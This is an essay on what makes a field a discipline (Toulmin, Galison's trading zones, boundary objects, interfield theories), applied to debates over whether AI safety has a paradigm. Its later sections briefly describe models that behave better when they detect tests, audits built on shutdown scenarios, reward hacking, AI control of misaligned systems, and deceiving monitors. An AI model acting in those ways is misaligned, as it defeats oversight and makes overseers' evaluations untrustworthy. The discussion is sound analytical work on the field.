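Toulmin calls a discipline compact if it meets five conditions. Its members share specific and realistic aims. Those aims place demands on everyone who does the work professionally. Members argue about whether a new concept or method would help to meet those demands. They have forums, such as journals and meetings, where these arguments can lead the group to accept or reject a proposal. Finally, they judge the arguments by the same shared aims. The established physical sciences are the standard examples.

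A diffuse discipline meets these conditions only loosely, and a would-be discipline mostly does not meet them yet. Toulmin put much of the behavioural science of his time in this last group. Its researchers had no agreed set of problems, so they had no consistent way to test new ideas, and they lacked a professional organisation that could have settled the matter. As a result, their theoretical debates defended general approaches instead of interpreting particular findings, much like the arguments between rival schools that Kuhn described. Toulmin also allowed that some activities are not organised as disciplines and that some could not be.

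None of the five conditions requires a single theory. Hassan (2011), in *Is information systems a discipline?*, uses this point to criticise researchers who study how organisations use information technology. Many of them assumed that a discipline must be rigid and have only one theory, and concluded that their varied field should not become a discipline. They also believed the field had to keep changing because the technology changed quickly. Hassan recommends that they agree on their intellectual ideals and work on their concepts and theories, which would let them keep their variety.

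Toulmin's classification is more useful to members of a field than to outsiders. As *Goodnight's Speculative Inquiry* explains, Toulmin implied that only people trained in a discipline could assess its arguments. A funder who wants to know whether a group's aims are realistic would then have to ask the group. His conditions also concern what happens inside a discipline and do not explain how people with different aims work together.

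### Trading zones and the Monte Carlo method

The historian Peter Galison studied this kind of cooperation in twentieth-century physics. In *Image and Logic* (1997), he treated theorists, experimenters and instrument makers as separate subcultures, each with its own skills and standards. He borrowed the idea of a "trading zone" from anthropology. Two peoples can trade fish for baskets if they agree on the exchange, even if they disagree about what either is worth in some wider sense or why anyone would want it. If they trade regularly, they may develop a pidgin, a simplified language used for little besides trade. If people start using it for everything and children grow up speaking it, it becomes a full language, called a creole.

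Galison's main example is the Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to solve problems too complicated to calculate directly. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wondered how often a player would win at solitaire. He realised that it would be easier to play many games and count the wins than to work out the probability. He and John von Neumann saw that they could simulate neutrons in a nuclear weapon the same way, and in 1948 their colleagues ran the first such calculations on the electronic computer ENIAC.

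The calculation follows one imaginary neutron at a time. If neutrons travel an average distance λ between collisions, the probability that one goes further than s without colliding is e^(−s/λ). The computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1, sets it equal to this probability and solves for the distance:

s = −λ ln u.

If λ is 3 centimetres and u happens to be 0.5, the neutron travels about 2.1 centimetres before it hits something. Another random number decides whether the collision deflects the neutron, absorbs it or splits an atom and releases more neutrons. After following thousands of neutrons, the computer reports what proportion escaped. If the true proportion is p and the computer has followed N independent neutrons, the typical error is

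√(p(1 − p)/N).

With p at 0.37, the error is about 5 percentage points for 100 neutrons and about half a point for 10,000.

People from several professions could contribute without learning one another's subjects. A physicist could supply λ, a statistician could reduce the error and an engineer could make the machine run faster. Some thought the method approximated the solution to an equation, while others thought it was closer to nature than any equation because collisions really do happen at random. According to Galison, they could work together without settling this because they shared a working language of random numbers, samples and errors. Simulation later became a speciality with people who had trained in it from the start, much as a pidgin becomes a creole.

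The idea of a trading zone fills a gap in Kuhn's account. Politi notes that neither Kuhn nor Wray explained how researchers from different specialties collaborate. A trading zone does not need a common language that can express everything two specialties know, and Kuhn was probably right that no such language is possible. Galison also thought that physics was more stable because it was divided. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers seldom changed their practices at the same time, so when one group went through an upheaval, the others could carry on.

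The Monte Carlo researchers had unusual advantages: a military project, plenty of money, some of the world's few electronic computers, and the ability to compare answers. Groups that only attend the same meetings may develop a common jargon without having to produce a result that depends on it.

### One museum, several purposes

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) studied a case in which people needed even less common language, the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changes in the environment drive evolution, which required detailed records from across the state. Annie Alexander, the amateur naturalist who paid for the museum, wanted to preserve a record of California's animals before they disappeared. The university wanted prestige. Trappers supplied some of the specimens,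 usually for money.

Grinnell gave collectors strict instructions, because a specimen was of little use to him without notes on the date, location and habitat. Trappers could follow these instructions without knowing any evolutionary theory, and Grinnell could use what they collected even though he didn't share their interests.

Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", meaning objects flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. They described four types. A repository, such as the museum's collection, lets people take what they need without negotiating with one another. An ideal type, such as a diagram or a species description, is vague enough to apply in many places. A shared outline, such as a map of California, lets each group fill in different details, as when conservationists marked trails and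 campsites and biologists marked ecological zones. A standard form, such as Grinnell's field notes, makes records from different people comparable.

Later researchers used Grinnell's records to study how animals' ranges had changed. Craig Moritz and colleagues returned to his sites in Yosemite National Park in the early 2000s and reported in 2008 that the elevation limits of half of the 28 small mammal species they monitored had shifted substantially, moving up by about 500 metres on average. They could make this comparison because the original collectors had written down exactly where they worked.

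Besides goodwill, the museum depended on Grinnell's standards and on Alexander's money, which gave people a reason to follow them. Star complained in 2010 that many people had adopted the idea of flexible interpretation but neglected the working arrangements behind it. Almost any object means different things to different people, so flexible interpretation explains very little unless someone can show what work the groups do with the object.

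Groups can coordinate more closely when they share techniques as well as objects. Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who studied cancer research, found that many laboratories had adopted a "standardized" package that combined a theory about oncogenes (genes that can contribute to cancer) with techniques for recombining DNA. Because the package moved easily between laboratories, it linked lines of research that had been separate. Fujimura called the result a scientific bandwagon, a term that recalls Masterman's worry about untested techniques. The package suited the problem well, but no one could have known that in advance from how quickly laboratories adopted it.

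### Theories that connect two fields

Sometimes researchers do eventually find a theory that links their fields. In *Interfield Theories* (1977), Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull described a field as having a central problem, facts that bear on it, techniques, and expectations about what a solution should look like. They argued that biologists had often linked fields with an interfield theory, which explains how the things that one field studies are related to the things that another studies. Such a theory may identify where something is located, what it is made of, what function it has or what causes it. Many philosophers had instead expected links between fields to be reductions, in which one field's theory follows logically from another's.

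Their clearest example is the chromosome theory of heredity. In the early 1900s, breeders crossed plants and animals and counted the offspring with each trait. They inferred that each parent carries hereditary factors in pairs and passes on one from each pair. Researchers studying cells under the microscope had seen that chromosomes also come in pairs, which separate when sperm and eggs form. Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri proposed that the hereditary factors are in or on the chromosomes.

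From the theory, breeders learned where their factors were and microscopists learned what chromosomes did. Organisms have many more inherited traits than chromosomes, so the theory also implied that some factors must share a chromosome and should tend to be inherited together. Neither group would have reached this conclusion from its own results. Breeders had believed that all factors were inherited independently, and had to correct this when they found traits that were inherited together.

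In 1916 Calvin Bridges reported an even more direct test on fruit flies. When a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white. Bridges inferred from the breeding results that the rare white-eyed daughters must have received both of their mother's X chromosomes, which had failed to separate, and a Y chromosome from their father. He looked at their cells under the microscope and found exactly this combination.

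Genetics and the study of cells remained separate fields, with their own techniques and problems. But each field now had evidence that could show the other was wrong, which is a much stronger connection than a shared map or vocabulary.

### Telling division from fragmentation

A fair objection to these ideas is that they make it too easy to count as a field. Galison, Star and Griesemer, and Darden and Maull all began with collaborations that worked, and their concepts describe how people cooperate without specifying when cooperation has failed. Any loose collection of projects has something in common, even if only a conference, a funder or a fashionable word. Its supporters could call the conference a trading zone, the word a boundary object and their disagreements healthy specialisation. The objection applies to AI safety's sub-fields as much as to any others.

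How groups respond when their results conflict is better evidence. *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2021) quotes a 1969 proposal that each discipline needs the findings of others as a check on its own generalisations. For example, if psychology and sociology departments both claim that a statement about power or leadership is valid, it cannot be true in one department and false in the other. In a working division of labour, someone notices such a contradiction and at least one side has to respond, as the breeders did when they found linked traits. In a fragmented field, contradictory claims can stay in different textbooks for decades because nobody compares them. An observer could therefore look for cases where one group changed its mind because of another group's results. Citations are weaker evidence, since people often cite work from neighbouring groups out of politeness.

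What a group gains by narrowing its subject also matters. Wray discusses a dispute in which Galileo claimed that an object's shape does not affect whether it floats. His opponents showed that a ball of ebony sinks while a thin piece of the same wood stays on the surface. Galileo responded by restricting his theory to bodies in the water, which made their result irrelevant. The restricted theory was accurate, even though the restriction looks like an evasion, and physicists later explained the floating piece separately by surface tension. His opponents would have had good reason to complain if the restriction had not made his theory more accurate, or if nobody had ever taken up the problem he set aside.

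Specialists have a reason to avoid examining such questions closely. *Specialized Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2014) compares specialties to medieval guilds, which can work efficiently and maintain high standards but can also become monopolies. If the same few people review a specialty's papers and grant applications, they may protect a weak method for a long time. A neighbouring group with independent evidence helps guard against this, provided the specialists cannot ignore it.

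Division can also leave problems that nobody works on. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1969 that specialties should overlap like the scales of a fish, so that together they cover the whole subject. He thought university departments encouraged people to cluster on the same topics and leave gaps between them. Jacobs objects that Campbell overlooked competition, since ambitious scholars can build reputations by working on neglected topics. Competition should fill the gaps that people can see, but it is less likely to help when a gap lies between two literatures with no readers in common.

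The information scientist Don Swanson found a gap like this in medicine in 1986. Some papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, often have unusually thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups did not cite one another, and Swanson, who was not a doctor, suggested that fish oil might help. In a small trial published in 1989, it improved cold tolerance in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in the others. Each literature was reasonably sound by its own standards, so an assessment of either specialty alone would have missed the gap between them.

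## Three accounts of where AI safety stands

Researchers in AI safety disagree about which of these histories their field resembles. Some think it still lacks the concepts needed to align a very powerful system. Others think machine learning already provides workable methods and that progress will come from using them. A third group sees AI safety as a practical problem, closer to making air travel safe than to explaining electricity, and doubts that it should imitate a natural science.

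### Missing concepts

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, once asked John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, whether Wentworth's own subject, "natural abstraction", was a good paradigm for alignment. As Arnold recalls in *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, Wentworth said no, but thought it would probably lead to a paradigm closer to the right one. Arnold asked how many paradigms away the right one was, and Wentworth guessed "maybe 3". The guess was offhand, and Arnold reported it from memory. If it is right, though, researchers will have to develop and then outgrow several sets of basic concepts, and one such change took Kuhn's electricians about forty years.

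Natural abstraction is the idea that some concepts suit the world so well that any capable mind would arrive at them. Wentworth's main example, in the 2025 update of *The Plan*, is a gas in a closed box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so knowledge of individual molecules soon becomes useless, however intelligent the observer is. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful because collisions don't change them. A person, an alien and an AI would all need those three quantities to predict what the gas will do.

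Wentworth calls a summary of this kind a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions. An observer must be able to estimate it from many different parts of the system, as someone can estimate the temperature of a gas from any corner of the box. It must also account for everything that distant parts reveal about one another. If X₁ and X₂ are the states of two distant parts and Λ is the summary, then

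P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Someone who already knows the temperature, in other words, learns nothing more about one corner of the box by examining another.

Wentworth hopes that such a theory will help researchers identify the concepts inside an AI system, choose one that describes what people want, and make it the target of the system's search for solutions. Much of the theory is missing. For example, it may identify the quantities that belong in a law about gases, but not the law that relates them. Wentworth understands even less about how a neural network comes to represent such quantities. At the end of 2025 he was looking for the next step and wrote that he did not yet know what it would look like.

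One reader of the update objected that he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, as Bacon complained Aristotle's followers did, and that his progress seemed slow compared with his own expectations. The reader also doubted that concepts such as love and humour are natural in this sense, since they may depend on having a human kind of mind. The gas may be an unusually easy case, just as temperature was unusually easy to measure.

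Dovetail and other agent foundations researchers share Wentworth's view that definitions have to come first. The best-known version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. The chapter on how companies plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*). Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if alchemists in the year 1100 had offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, every plan would have failed. They conclude that the number of plans for aligning superintelligence is not reassuring. In their view, researchers in a mature field would have theories about how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, would compare these theories with data, and would know which internal signals to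 watch (online supplement, *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*).

Yudkowsky and Soares are particularly critical of people who say they will manage the danger by measuring it. Their example is the *Titan*, a submersible that took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its owner, OceanGate, had fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges that were meant to give warning before it failed. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the gauges afterwards showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The *Titan* made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

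The example supports the claim that a measurement is of little use to people who cannot interpret it. But outside experts had warned OceanGate about the design, and the company had fired its director of marine operations after he called the submersible unsafe. The managers ignored what others already knew, so the accident is evidence about how companies behave as well as missing theory.

Medicine is also a more encouraging comparison than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They note that doctors who believed in the four humours could not have saved anyone from rabies. Yet Louis Pasteur vaccinated people against rabies in 1885, long before anyone understood what a virus was. He needed some theory, but much less than a modern virologist has. He could also test the vaccine on dogs first, so early failures would not kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will be able to fail safely with superintelligence,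 because the first serious failure could kill everyone. Their case therefore depends less on the state of the theory than on whether experiments with weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave.

The comparison with alchemy can also support optimism. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* observes that someone looking at alchemy in 1700 would have seen only centuries of failure, even though better techniques and equipment were then turning it into a science. Someone looking in 1100 would also have seen failure, so a lack of success cannot show whether alignment research is closer to the alchemy of 1100 or of 1700. The chemists also succeeded partly because they gave up on making gold and studied how materials behave, a change alignment researchers could not make without abandoning the purpose of their field.

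### Machine learning as a working paradigm

In 2022 the researcher Cameron Berg accepted that research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) was pre-paradigmatic, and tried to supply the questions it lacked. He proposed five: what kind of learning algorithm AGI will use, what is most likely to go wrong with it, how people could prevent this, how they could get the preventive measures put into practice, and how much time they have. Berg thought a research programme that neglected any of these would probably fail.

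Wentworth replied that none of them needed an answer. He wanted a theory of agents that resembled thermodynamics, which sets limits on every heat engine regardless of its design. For example, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T_h and gives it off at T_c can turn at most a fraction

1 − T_c/T_h

of the heat into work. With a boiler at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is one third, whether the engine uses steam or some other fluid. Wentworth expected the most important facts about alignment to be just as general. He also thought that work on a particular design would soon be out of date, because the leading designs in machine learning seemed to change about every five years.

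Berg answered with an analogy to dogs. Some training methods work on every breed, but an Afghan hound may need extra training that a golden retriever does not. Similarly, two AI systems might be dangerous for the same general reason and still need different remedies. The history of the heat engine partly supports him. Engineers built and improved steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of their efficiency in 1824. Wentworth argues that trial and error works well in engineering only where theory has already narrowed the possibilities. Early steam engines seem to be an exception, although their boilers often exploded.

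Another reader of Berg's framework questioned the assumption behind Wentworth's reply, that alignment requires a complete scientific and philosophical revolution. The reader considered this the starting assumption of one school, whose members will naturally think it too early to ask specific questions about AGI, rather than a neutral description of the field. The reader belonged to a different school, which tries to combine existing paradigms from other disciplines, and thought both schools might produce something valuable. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, has similarly denied that mechanistic interpretability is pre-paradigmatic.

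One alignment researcher went further and argued that the word "pre-paradigmatic" was convenient for the people who used it. The researcher found it almost entirely on LessWrong and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has funded much AI safety research. The researcher argued that if funders say they want pre-paradigmatic work, the people they pay have a reason never to leave that stage. The label also lets them avoid policy positions that might divide the community or upset donors. These incentives may be real, but they do not show that the description is wrong. Employees of AI companies also have incentives to believe that existing methods will be enough.

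The fullest recent case for existing methods comes from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, one of those companies. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he wrote that the problem increasingly looked solvable. His main evidence was a test called automated auditing. An AI "auditor" receives a scenario, such as one in which the model under test will soon be shut down unless it harms someone. The auditor tries to get the model to misbehave, and another AI judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became markedly better aligned between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved around the same time.

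Leike thought the most important lesson was that simple changes to training worked very well. His colleagues wanted to stop models from acting against people's interests when carrying out tasks on their own, so they added some examples of good behaviour, practice scenarios and artificial data for the system that scores the model's answers. In tests for this misbehaviour, it fell to almost nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

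This work has a defined problem, a stock of techniques and an agreed score, so it looks a good deal like Kuhn's normal science. But Leike calls the score very imperfect, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Anthropic's researchers estimated the size of this effect by examining their models' internal workings. They also found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to detect tests, and the final version detected fewer tests and behaved better. This evidence is stronger than the score alone, but it comes from the same company and covers only its own models.

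Leike does not think current methods will be enough for superintelligence. He expects many techniques to no longer work in the same way once researchers can no longer read and understand what their models produce. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, likewise pairs the warning in its title with the view that most current language models are fairly well aligned.

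One of the measures Leike mentions shows why the problem is hard. When a weaker model supervises a stronger one, researchers can calculate the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (S − W)/(C − W).

Here W is the weaker model's score on a task, C is the stronger model's score after training on correct answers, and S is the stronger model's score after training on the weaker model's answers. If W is 60, C is 80 and S is 75, the stronger model has recovered three quarters of the gap between W and C. But researchers need the correct answers to calculate all three scores. They can therefore use the measure to rehearse for tasks that nobody can mark, but not on those tasks themselves. Leike reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear answers, and did not really know why.

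Leike's plan is to build an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to continue the work. He argues that people will be able to check a researcher at roughly their own level, even if they could not check a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares regard plans to let AI do the alignment work as typical of an immature field. Wentworth expects to hand some work to AI if time is short, but thinks people will still need to understand enough to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. A reader of Leike's article objected that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model might all make the same mistake and fail to notice it.

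Arnold's question about paradigms came out of a similar dispute. He remembered, without being sure of the details, that Wentworth had argued with Ryan Greenblatt about AI control, the attempt to get useful work from AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Greenblatt did not recall the exact conversation but found it plausible. He said control could help people get a huge amount of useful work out of AI, some of which might go towards aligning more powerful systems. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Wentworth, as Arnold remembered it, thought control dealt with a manageable part of the problem and was unlikely to lead to anything better.

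Arnold concluded that people should ask whether a promising approach makes progress on its own problems and whether it is likely to open up research that leads to better paradigms. The second question is very hard to answer in advance. Bohr's theory of the atom, for instance, was very productive but did not give rise to the wave mechanics that replaced it. One of Arnold's readers suggested that it is more practical to check whether the research is valuable only if its assumptions are right or also helps to reveal where they are wrong. Automated auditing might pass this test if it regularly uncovered kinds of misbehaviour that its designers had not expected, rather than only confirming that they had removed the kinds they already knew about.

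### A practical problem

Shimi, who had compared alignment with complexity theory, did not want alignment researchers to adopt a single paradigm. He described their aim as "make AIs well-behaved" and divided the work into three kinds. Some researchers try to establish which AIs people will build. Others ask what "well-behaved" should mean. A third group assumes answers to both questions and tries to solve the resulting problem or prove that it is unsolvable.

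One of Shimi's examples is a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about machines that learn what people want by watching them. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine cannot tell which from behaviour alone, even if it is designed to favour simple explanations. It also needs assumptions about how people act irrationally. This is a serious obstacle for researchers who define good behaviour by the preferences people's actions reveal, but it matters less to those who define it differently. Shimi wanted researchers to state their definitions so that readers could tell which results applied to each.

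Shimi had two reasons for opposing a single paradigm. A complete theory of something fundamental, such as agency, might make alignment easy, but it could take decades or centuries to develop, and powerful AI might arrive much sooner. Researchers could instead agree on one definition of the problem and start solving it, but he thought they knew too little to choose one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then writing about how soon powerful AI might arrive, replied that Shimi's division was an attempt to make the field paradigmatic, because it fitted several paradigms into a shared structure. Shimi agreed. Kokotajlo also asked what anyone should do differently as a result. Shimi answered mainly that people should split the large rival proposals into their separate assumptions to see where they disagreed.

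Another participant argued that alignment researchers paid too much attention to Kuhn and too little to engineering projects such as the Apollo programme. People in AI safety mostly agree on the goal and are uncertain how to reach it, whereas physicists without a paradigm may disagree about what counts as progress. The participant also expected theories of AI agents to be as complicated as biology, so much of the work would remain after researchers understood the general picture. However, the comparison with Apollo partly supports Wentworth. Apollo's engineers had to solve an enormous number of practical problems, but they could use Newton's mechanics to predict where the spacecraft would go.

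*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes a more radical practical argument. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, wrote it in response to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published a few days earlier. He draws on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with the dangers of software for decades, especially the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson. In this tradition, safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers, rules and surroundings, so nobody can establish the safety of an AI model by examining the model alone.

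Dobbe thinks AI researchers often confuse safety with reliability, a property a single component can have. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still be dangerous if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, an AI weather forecast for airlines can be wrong without causing an accident, because pilots receive new measurements during the flight and know how to respond to unexpected conditions. On this view, researchers who train a model to give fewer harmful answers have improved one component. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that organisations should often use simpler systems where mistakes could be dangerous.

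A system-safety engineer would look at the *Titan* differently from Yudkowsky and Soares, and would ask why OceanGate's managers could overrule the employee who objected. Any explanation of the accident seems to need an answer to that question. But the aviation example works because engineers know roughly how a weather forecast can go wrong and what a pilot can do about it. Designing a safe organisation around a highly capable AI agent requires knowing what the agent might do, including whether it might deceive the people who monitor it. Wentworth and Leike are both trying to find this out, by very different methods, and system safety is not a substitute for their research.

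### Whether practical goals can come first

Kuhn exempted fields serving an outside need from part of his account, but he said little about how such fields should use theory. In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn developed an answer they called "finalization", from the Latin word for a goal. They meant a stage at which economic, social or political purposes guide how a science's theory develops, and not only how it is applied.

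Their model begins with an exploratory phase, when no theory is strong enough to organise the field. Researchers then develop such a theory and mostly take their problems from it. Once the theory is mature, as in much of physics and chemistry, it no longer determines what they should do next, and society can ask them to extend it in useful directions. Practical problems can attract researchers during the exploratory phase too, as in cancer research when the model was proposed, and often bring money and institutional support. But at that stage it is largely luck whether a practical problem is also scientifically productive.

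If AI safety is still in an exploratory phase, the thesis counts against letting its practical goal direct its research. Funders can pay for work on whatever seems most dangerous, but they cannot assume that researchers can make progress on it. Delbrück instead chose to study phages because they were simple.

The thesis leaves more room for the practical view than this suggests. In the thesis, mature theory is only one of three developments that could open a science to outside goals. Another is a partial retreat from causal to functional explanation, as in psychology. A company that trains a model until it behaves well, without knowing exactly why the training works, has made a somewhat similar compromise. The third is the need to combine traditional analysis with ecological approaches, which has something in common with Dobbe's insistence on studying whole systems. Critics also complained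 that its proponents had never shown that any theory is complete in the sense the thesis required.

A field can also borrow mature theory from neighbouring fields. AI safety researchers can use statistics, cryptography and what system-safety engineers know about accidents, and in those areas practical goals may guide research quite well. They have no comparable theory of what goals a neural network will learn, or of how its behaviour will change as it becomes more capable. The finalization thesis therefore gives some support to Dobbe's programme for ordinary uses of AI, but it also supports Wentworth's concern about systems whose behaviour nobody yet knows how to predict.

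### Problems that rival schools recognise

*Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal for a new line of alignment research, describes two opposite mistakes to avoid when choosing between these approaches. Researchers who start from ideas that are too abstract may not reach anything practical in time, while those who experiment on today's models without enough theory may get results that do not apply to much more powerful ones.

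They also disagree about how to interpret recent models' behaviour. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that some researchers had expected advanced AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, but today's models are much more like people, and that this failed prediction should reduce confidence in those researchers' other claims. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to such evidence that current systems are still weak, and that a more capable one may behave well only because it detects that people are watching. Better behaviour in ordinary tests is unlikely to settle the argument, because both sides can explain it.

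The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa has proposed a way to make progress without first resolving such disagreements. Wentworth had advised people in a pre-paradigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts and strategies to one another. Kwa thought this advice misunderstood Kuhn. As Kwa reads him, an approach becomes a paradigm when it solves problems that researchers in rival schools already consider important, as Franklin's did with the Leyden jar. Kwa therefore thought researchers should find out which problems other schools care about and use their own methods to try to solve them. He suggested looking for problems that would matter to Soares, Leike, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and David Bau, who each represent a different cluster of alignment research.

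A comment on Arnold's article gives a reason to expect this to work. People with very different concepts can usually agree that a machine does not run. If someone gets it running, the others have to concede that the method worked, whatever they think of the theory behind it. The method still has to solve other problems before it can guide a whole field. The difficulty in AI safety is that nobody has yet built the most important machine, so researchers have to find problems in existing systems that resemble the problems they fear.

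One candidate is determining whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well given a real opportunity to do harm. Leike's team treats a model's awareness of tests as something to measure and reduce, while Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody can tell which warning signs reflect genuine strategy and which are role-play. Both sides would find it hard to dismiss a method that used a model's internal workings to predict misbehaviour in new situations and kept succeeding as models became more capable. Another candidate is determining how people can judge research they could not have done themselves. Leike needs an answer before he can rely on AI systems to do research, and Wentworth needs one to recognise plausible nonsense.

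Dobbe would probably find both results useful, but he would not accept either as proof of safety. A company could know exactly what its model would do and still sell it to someone who wanted to use it for harm.

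## Do AI safety researchers agree on their problem and their words?

To follow Kwa's advice to work on problems that rival schools recognise, researchers must be able to say what those problems are. Many groups have published lists of problems. Two of the best known, published nine years apart, show more agreement about what to study than about what the terms mean.

### Two lists of problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to discuss AI accidents without relying on extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They described five problems that researchers could already study by experiment, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

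If the robot knocked over a vase to clean faster, that would be a negative side effect. If it switched off its vision so that it found no mess, that would be reward hacking. In both cases the designer has given it the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns cases where the designer knows the right objective but cannot often check whether the robot meets it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, for example, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Safe exploration means the robot doesn't experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. A robust robot trained in a factory would notice that an office may need gentler cleaning products.

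The examples are easy to follow, but some of the terms are very hard to define. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the present state of the room, s, and its initial state, s₀:

penalty = d(s, s₀).

This robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can also cause harm. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constantly changing or as staying the same. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory. By that measure, a robot that can only choose whether to press a button has one bit of influence, whether the button cuts off power to a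 million homes or works a desk lamp. Researchers could agree that side effects were worth studying before they had an exact definition of a side effect.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also largely assumed that the designer had good intentions. It supported research on privacy, security and fairness but treated these as separate subjects. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, examined what this leaves out by comparing three of the five problems with real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, and the operator was looking at a phone. In the 2016 paper's terms, this was unsafe exploration, because Uber was using public roads to collect data for a system it expected to make mistakes. But US accident investigators also blamed the company's poor safety culture. Managers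 could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car at any time but had come to rely on it too much.

A car that recognised the woman would have braked no matter how careless the managers were, which is a good reason to work on the technical problem. But the list still has no term for what the managers did wrong. Raji and Dobbe also point out that a company may sell a product it knows harms people, which "side effect" describes poorly.

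Their third case, IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment, is less convincing. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients. Raji and Dobbe attribute the project's closure partly to Watson's failure to account for a breakthrough drug from 2018, but the hospital had ended the project before then.

By 2025 the list of problems had grown much longer. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen research agendas. A committee of eight wrote a draft, then revised it after comments from more than 100 attendees of a conference in Singapore that April. Participants came from 11 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIRI, as well as Chinese universities and several governments' AI safety institutes.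 Reward hacking, scalable oversight and robustness remain on the list, which suggests that the 2016 list identified lasting problems. Newer topics include tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability and ways to monitor what people run on computer chips.

Such a varied group could agree partly because the document commits them to little. It describes open questions in each area without ranking them, and it leaves out policy research. Its glossary explicitly does not claim that its definitions are better than anyone else's. Song and colleagues note that researchers define "alignment" in several ways, some of them incompatible. A common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists largely do not know what goals or values current systems have, if any. As a result, much research treats alignment in practice as making AI behave as intended. Leike's automated audits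 fit that definition well, but Wentworth, who wants to choose a system's internal target, would consider intended behaviour only part of the problem.

"Control" is another word with two uses. In the glossary, it means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. Greenblatt's use of the word is stricter, because the methods have to work even if the system is misaligned. The boundary between the document's own areas also depends on what counts as the system. By its definitions, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if the filter is part of the system, and to control if the system is only the language model. (The document uses this example itself but assigns the filter to the wrong areas.)

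The participants did not agree about the facts either. Song and colleagues repeat the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible within the next several years, while others think it likely. The "consensus" in their paper's title is therefore about which questions deserve research. The list of questions resembles what Star and Griesemer call a boundary object, since each group can use it without accepting the others' reasons for it.

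The later document improves on the 2016 list in one respect. The problems on that list were mostly about how to carry out the designer's intentions, which were assumed to be good. Song and colleagues also ask whether the designer has specified the right thing for users and for society. They think people will always disagree about how AI should behave, and they suggest studying procedures such as voting to manage that disagreement. This doesn't settle whose intentions an AI should follow, but the question is now among the problems to be studied.

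### What belongs to the field

Many AI safety researchers would probably accept a very broad definition of their subject. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini call it the Safety Conception. It counts research as AI safety if the research aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This includes work on biased hiring software as clearly as work on systems that resist shutdown.

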